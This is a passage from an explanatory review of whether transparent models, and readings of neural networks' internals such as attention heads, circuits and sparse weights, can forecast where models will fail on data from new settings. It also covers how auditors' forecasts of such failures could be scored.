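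Other evidence is less favourable to transparent models. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) used features of gene transcripts to predict a biological response in human cells. When models trained on one cell line were tested on another, boosted trees did about as well as ridge regression, a transparent linear method. When models trained on data from the second day of the experiment were tested on data from the seventh, both methods did poorly. The paper concludes that the response had changed, which no choice of model could fix.

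*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. Some test sets had a different share of positive cases from the training data, and others contained only outcomes in a range missing from it. The comparison included no opaque models, so its results can show which transparent method to choose, but not whether to choose a transparent method over an opaque one. On ordinary test sets, explainable boosting machines were among the best methods at predicting numbers, while no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes.

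In two comparisons described earlier, rules did better on data from elsewhere, but people had edited the rules in both. The warning system from Guangzhou did better than the random forest on American records. In the contract study, the only one of these to use text, the best rules beat the neural network, but one engineer's rules did far worse. The choice of engineer therefore mattered more than the choice between rules and a network.

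A transparent model therefore won't necessarily perform well elsewhere just because people can read it. The smooth curves did better at filling gaps, but there is no comparable evidence that transparent models stay accurate when treatment or recording changes. In those cases, the advantage of a transparent model is that a reviewer may be able to predict the failure.

### Scoring an auditor's forecast

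Researchers could test whether auditors do predict failures. The auditors would write down their forecasts before anyone opened the external data, and deposit them with someone outside the team. They would also commit in advance to the model, the definition of the outcome and the choice of cases, since a small change to any of these afterwards could make a wrong forecast count as correct.

The forecasts have to cover each rule as well as the whole model, because an overall estimate can be right by accident if the auditors are too pessimistic about one rule and too optimistic about another. For a decision list, they would forecast each rule's accuracy. For an ensemble, they could forecast the death rate among the patients each rule covers.

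The simplest rival is a forecast that nothing will change. Suppose the external data for the three-rule model turn out as follows.

| Rule | Forecast of no change | Auditors' forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% to 70% | 65% |

Taking the middle of the auditors' range, their average error is 4.3 points, compared with 11 for the forecast of no change. But if the third rule had held up and been right 93% of the time, the auditors' average error would have been 13.7 points, against 1.7 for no change. A fair test has to include such false alarms. Most rules in a good model will probably change little, so auditors who raise many doubts could easily do worse than the no-change forecast.

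A wide range should not earn full marks merely because it contains the answer. For a range from l to u that the auditors expect to be right 80% of the time, a standard penalty is

(u − l) + 10 × (the distance by which the result falls outside the range)

If the result is 65%, a range from 40% to 70% gets a penalty of 30. A range from 0% to 100% gets a penalty of 100, even though it always contains the result, and a narrow range from 90% to 97% gets 257.

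Chance also affects the accuracy observed in the external data. If a rule covers only 50 external cases and its true accuracy there is 65%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of almost 7 points, so even a forecast of exactly 65% would miss it by more than 5 points on average. Dividing each forecast error by its standard error, as Białek and colleagues do for whole models, stops rules that cover few cases from dominating the result.

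Scoring the rules that the auditors flagged in advance separately from the rest is fairer than scoring only the rules that changed a lot. Even if those are the rules that matter, scoring only them would bias the comparison against a forecast of no change, which is wrong about all of them by definition.

Some tougher rivals would show where any success came from:

- Reweighting shows how much of the change a program could have estimated from the new mix of cases.
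- A typical drop guards against general pessimism. The diabetes paper cites reviews in which the AUC of clinical prediction models fell by a median of 10% to 12% on external data. An auditor who predicts a fall for every model will often beat the forecast of no change without having learned anything from the rules.
- A second group of experts could forecast the results from the test scores and a description of the target setting, without seeing the rules. If they did as well as the auditors, the credit would belong to knowledge of the setting and not to reading the model.

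One audit would not settle the question, because a model may have only a few rules that change, and several of those may change for the same reason. Researchers would need forecasts for many models and several sites.

No published study appears to have scored auditors' forecasts in this way. The experts in the rating studies never forecast how a particular rule would perform in a particular setting. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) sets the related task of predicting how a language model will perform on an unfamiliar kind of text from only a few examples of it. An auditor of a transparent model often has to forecast without any labelled examples from the target setting.

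## Trying the same audit on neural networks

An auditor of a transparent model can read its rules, but may misjudge them. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, often millions or billions of them, and researchers have to infer its rules from those weights or from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. That inference can be wrong, so an auditor may judge a rule correctly and still be wrong about the network, because the network doesn't follow that rule.

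*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a misreading. A network translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" before "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, that makes it output the masculine word. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Researchers can't tell which from the training data, but they could by testing the network on a sentence about a female doctor.

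A reading can also be right on one kind of text and wrong on another, so distribution shift can affect the reading as well as the rule. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers linked an internal feature of a language model to refusing requests. The researchers had found this link in text formatted as chat, and it did not hold in ordinary web text.

### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether readings of a network can forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answer "true" or "false". Two rules fitted the training data:

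- **Counting:** the answer is "true" if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the answer is "true" if the numbers are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, counting requires o(n) = c(n). Nesting also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j. The string `())(()` separates the two rules:

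| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It has three brackets of each kind, so counting gives "true". Nesting gives "false", because the third symbol closes a bracket that nobody opened.

Every string in the training data satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a network could get a perfect test score with either one. The unfamiliar data consisted of 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. A network that counts brackets outputs "true" for all of them, while one that checks nesting outputs "false".

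Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers. They also varied the number of attention heads, the starting weights, the order of the training strings and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. All of the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 networks counted every time, and 61 of these had a single layer. Only 3 nested every time, and 28 did so on at least 90% of the strings.

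The paper describes the networks as clustering around distinct rules, but the clusters are loose. Only 53% of the networks reached a rate of "false" answers below 20% or above 80% and stayed there for the rest of training. Many of the others may not clearly follow any one rule.

### What the attention patterns predicted

A transformer's attention heads each set how much information to draw from every earlier symbol. The bracket networks gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head spread its attention from there. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones by that point, as at position 3 in the table. A head tracks violations if it gives all of them more attention than the other positions, or all of them less.

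They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Counting alone does not require this information, so they expected networks with such a head to nest.

This expectation was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered "false" to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was a less reliable guide, because 32% of the networks that answered this way had none.

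Li and colleagues also compared the head with two other predictors. One was a random forest that used five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight, without reference to violations. The other used only the training settings: depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives each predictor's AUC for telling nesting networks from the others.

| Predictor | New networks, settings mixed at random | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
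|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks had already been tested on unfamiliar strings, the researchers could predict a network's behaviour better from its training settings than from its internals. The internals were more useful for networks trained with new settings, where the settings alone did little better than guessing. The five statistics did about as well as the head in both cases, so understanding the pattern did not improve accuracy. But a program had to learn what the statistics meant from networks whose behaviour was already known, whereas the researchers could work out from the two rules what a hierarchical head should mean. An auditor with one network and no similar ones to compare it with needs that kind of reasoning.

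### A pattern can predict a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols, which removes any pattern. Some heads had always given more attention to violations, and networks with these heads nested less after the change, as expected if the heads carry out the rule. Other heads had attended to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads nested *more* after the change, so the heads had been hindering nesting even though their presence was a sign of it.

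Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The reversal appeared when they sorted the heads by behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which an auditor would not have. When they sorted by behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the second type also switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar strings.

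An auditor who finds a bad rule in a network therefore can't assume that deleting the pattern that revealed it will remove the rule. Deleting a rule with a weight of 0.6 from a rule ensemble lowers the score of every case it covers by exactly 0.6, but when part of a network is removed, other parts may compensate on some data and not on other data. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, although it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). If switching off part of a network doesn't lower its test score, that is therefore weak evidence that the part is unimportant on other data.

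### A shortcut that the test data could not show

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket and "false" if it was a closing one. On familiar data, this shortcut would be right for every "true" string but only half of the "false" ones, or about 75% overall. The networks scored at least 99% on that data, so they must have used a more accurate method there and switched to the shortcut only on the unfamiliar strings.

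All eighteen networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues think the shortcut is a leftover from early training that the networks had learned to suppress only on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through the same stage, and every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting. Both findings fit the explanation but do not prove it, because nobody located the leftover shortcut inside the networks.

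A dormant rule is easier to find in a transparent model than in a neural network. If no test case reaches the last rule of a decision list, the test score doesn't measure that rule, but an auditor can still read it. In the bracket study, the attention patterns showed that none of the eighteen one-layer networks had a hierarchical head. This correctly suggested that none of them would nest, but not what they would do instead. The researchers learned that from the networks' answers to the unfamiliar strings.

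### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network had to produce a question beginning "Does my dog". It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences these were always the same word.

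The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 networks, and 76% of those 59 mostly applied the main-clause rule to unfamiliar sentences. Such a head was present in 85% of the networks that did this. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks mostly applied the rule, and that using the head's presence or absence to predict whether a network would do so gives the right answer for 57. Predicting that every network would mostly apply the rule is right for 53, so checking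 for the head adds little accuracy.

One likely reason is the problem with the Spanish doctor. In familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the researchers' test too. Removing these heads' attention patterns changed the results on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so here too the pattern somewhat predicted the rule but did not clearly cause it.

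### Predicting a language model's errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied a much larger network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights. They predicted whether each of its answers was correct, rather than which rule it follows overall. They used five tasks, such as saying whether an item's price lies between two limits, and changed each in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as using a different currency format or adding typing errors.

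For each task, earlier research had identified a step in the model's method and where the model stores its result. The main prediction method uses that knowledge as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and copy the stored result of the step.
2. Run the model on an old question that it answers correctly, but put the copied result in place of its own.
3. Check whether the answer changes in the way the known method implies.
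4. Repeat with other old questions. The more often the answer changes as it should, the more likely it is that the model handled the new question properly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with using the model's confidence in its answer and with using probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal numbers, without any information about what those numbers do. The table shows the AUC of the best version of each method for one change to each task.

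| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which person does a sentence refer to? | Language of the names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recall of facts | Language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

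The method based on the known step did best on eight of the ten changes. An impressive result on familiar data can mislead. In the price task, one probe had an AUC of 0.96 on familiar data, compared with 0.91 for the method based on the known step, but the probe's AUC fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed. The probe had presumably picked up a proxy for correct answers.

The advantage was smaller where little was known about the model's method. The exam covers subjects from law to algebra, and researchers understand little of the model's approach beyond how it handles multiple choice. On familiar exam questions, confidence did slightly better than the known step, at 0.81 against 0.79. The changes were also fairly mild. The different currency format lowered the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%.

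Huang and colleagues conclude that the parts of a model that cause its answers are the most reliable predictors, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors that were not causes. These findings are compatible because a side effect of learning to nest can distinguish networks that all learned the same task in similar ways, but there is less reason to expect that side effect in a network trained differently. For a single model facing new inputs, a part that helps produce the answer is a safer predictor.

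### Scoring image networks from their inner workings

Other researchers reduce a network's internals to a single score. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which classify images. A program extracts a circuit, the internal connections that matter most for the network's answers. One score uses the circuits of different networks to predict which will do best on new images. Another compares a single network's circuits on familiar and new images to warn of falling accuracy after the network goes into use. Both scores need images from the target setting but no labels. The new images included sketches in place of photographs, tissue slides from other hospitals and satellite images from later years.

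Peng and colleagues report that the two scores correlated better with actual accuracy than existing measures did, by 13.4% and 34.1% on average. The best simple alternative, however, is ordinary test accuracy. The supplement to *Inside-Out* includes results for both on twelve tasks, each of which moves networks from one image style to another, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average rank correlation with accuracy in the new style (where 1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.90 for one version of the circuit score and 0.88 for test accuracy on the old style. The circuit score better predicted the size of the differences between networks, but it would have been little help to someone who only wanted to choose the best one.

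Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, dispense with images from the target setting altogether. They compare a network's circuits across the styles it trained on. If it recognises dogs in the same way in photographs and cartoons, and differently from horses, it may also cope with sketches. The score is

average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

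If these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the score is 0.5. Across 48 networks and the same four styles, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on a style left out of training was 0.88. The correlation with that accuracy was lower for the other predictors, at 0.73 for accuracy on the training styles, 0.72 for a method based on agreement between networks and 0.58 for thresholded confidence. The rival that nearly matched the circuit score in the supplement did much worse here, so the circuit score's advantage depends heavily on which networks one compares.

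The method also needs data from several sources. With only one training style, the correlation dropped to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by circuit score becomes stable as the number of styles grows, but they assume that a higher score goes with higher accuracy and support this assumption only by experiment.

*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* reports a similar result for four types of transformer on language tasks. The more modular their circuits were, the better they handled unfamiliar combinations, with a correlation of 0.94.

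None of these scores gives a person a rule to read. Like the estimators that use unlabelled data, they would serve in an audit as a warning that accuracy may fall. Banerjee and colleagues' method comes closest to a readable finding, because its table of similarities shows which classes a network is likely to confuse, such as dogs and horses.

### Networks built to be readable

Developers can also train a network so that its internals are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme versions, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

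One task was to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The researchers traced how a network did this. It detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over all the text so far, and chose two closing brackets if the average was high enough.

An average is a poor way to measure nesting, and the researchers predicted two ways it would fail. Extra opening brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average and make the network close a simple list twice. A very long list should lower the average and make the network close a nested list only once, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers had not read.

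Of these studies, this one comes closest to auditing a transparent model. The researchers read a rule, saw why it would fail, and found the failure on inputs they had designed to trigger it. But they reported two successes rather than a score over many predictions, so the result does not show how often such predictions are right. They also chose their three circuits because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to study.

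A larger obstacle is that the networks themselves need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained one by one, which was not true of the ordinary networks it examined.

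For a concept bottleneck, developers instead train the network to recognise concepts that experts consider important to a decision, then to base its answer on them. A doctor can then see which signs the network found in an X-ray, and correct them. Lee and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which such corrections significantly improved the results. That study tested the repair of individual predictions, not forecasts of where the network would fail. The experts' concepts often do not transfer to another task, and sometimes not even to another data set. Even with good concepts, an auditor can read only the step from concepts to answer. The step from image to concepts is still as hard to read as it would be without the bottleneck, and a change of X-ray machine could disrupt it.

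### Whether reading a network counts as evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation could be a form of evaluation in its own right, because two networks can have the same test score for very different reasons. They set three conditions. A claim about a network's internals must be possible to disprove, must hold up when others repeat the analysis or the data change, and must predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They rate four common methods, and none meets all three.

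| Method | Can be disproved | Can be reproduced | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into separate features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Attention patterns did predict how the bracket networks behaved on unseen strings, which makes the "no" for prediction from such patterns look too harsh, but they did so under conditions an auditor rarely has. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were artificial, with clear rules, and that they had hundreds of networks to compare. They also knew which two rules to tell apart, and so which pattern to look for. Even in these small networks, the attention patterns did not reveal a third possibility, the first-symbol shortcut. A hospital's network could have learned many rules that nobody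 has thought to look for.

Most readings also cover only a small part of a network. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues traced uses six internal channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers could explain what the channels do when the network closes a list, but the same channels may do something else in other code. Even in a transparent model, approving each rule does not mean approving the combination, and reviewers of a network have usually not seen most of its parts.

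*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that mapping circuits in detail often gives no useful warning of failures in practice. It proposes measuring properties of the network as a whole instead, much as doctors use a blood marker to judge a patient's outlook without tracing every cause. Such a marker might well predict failure better than a partial reading of the circuits. But the Pittsburgh team could not have learned from it that asthma was the problem, so they would have had nothing specific to ask the doctors about.
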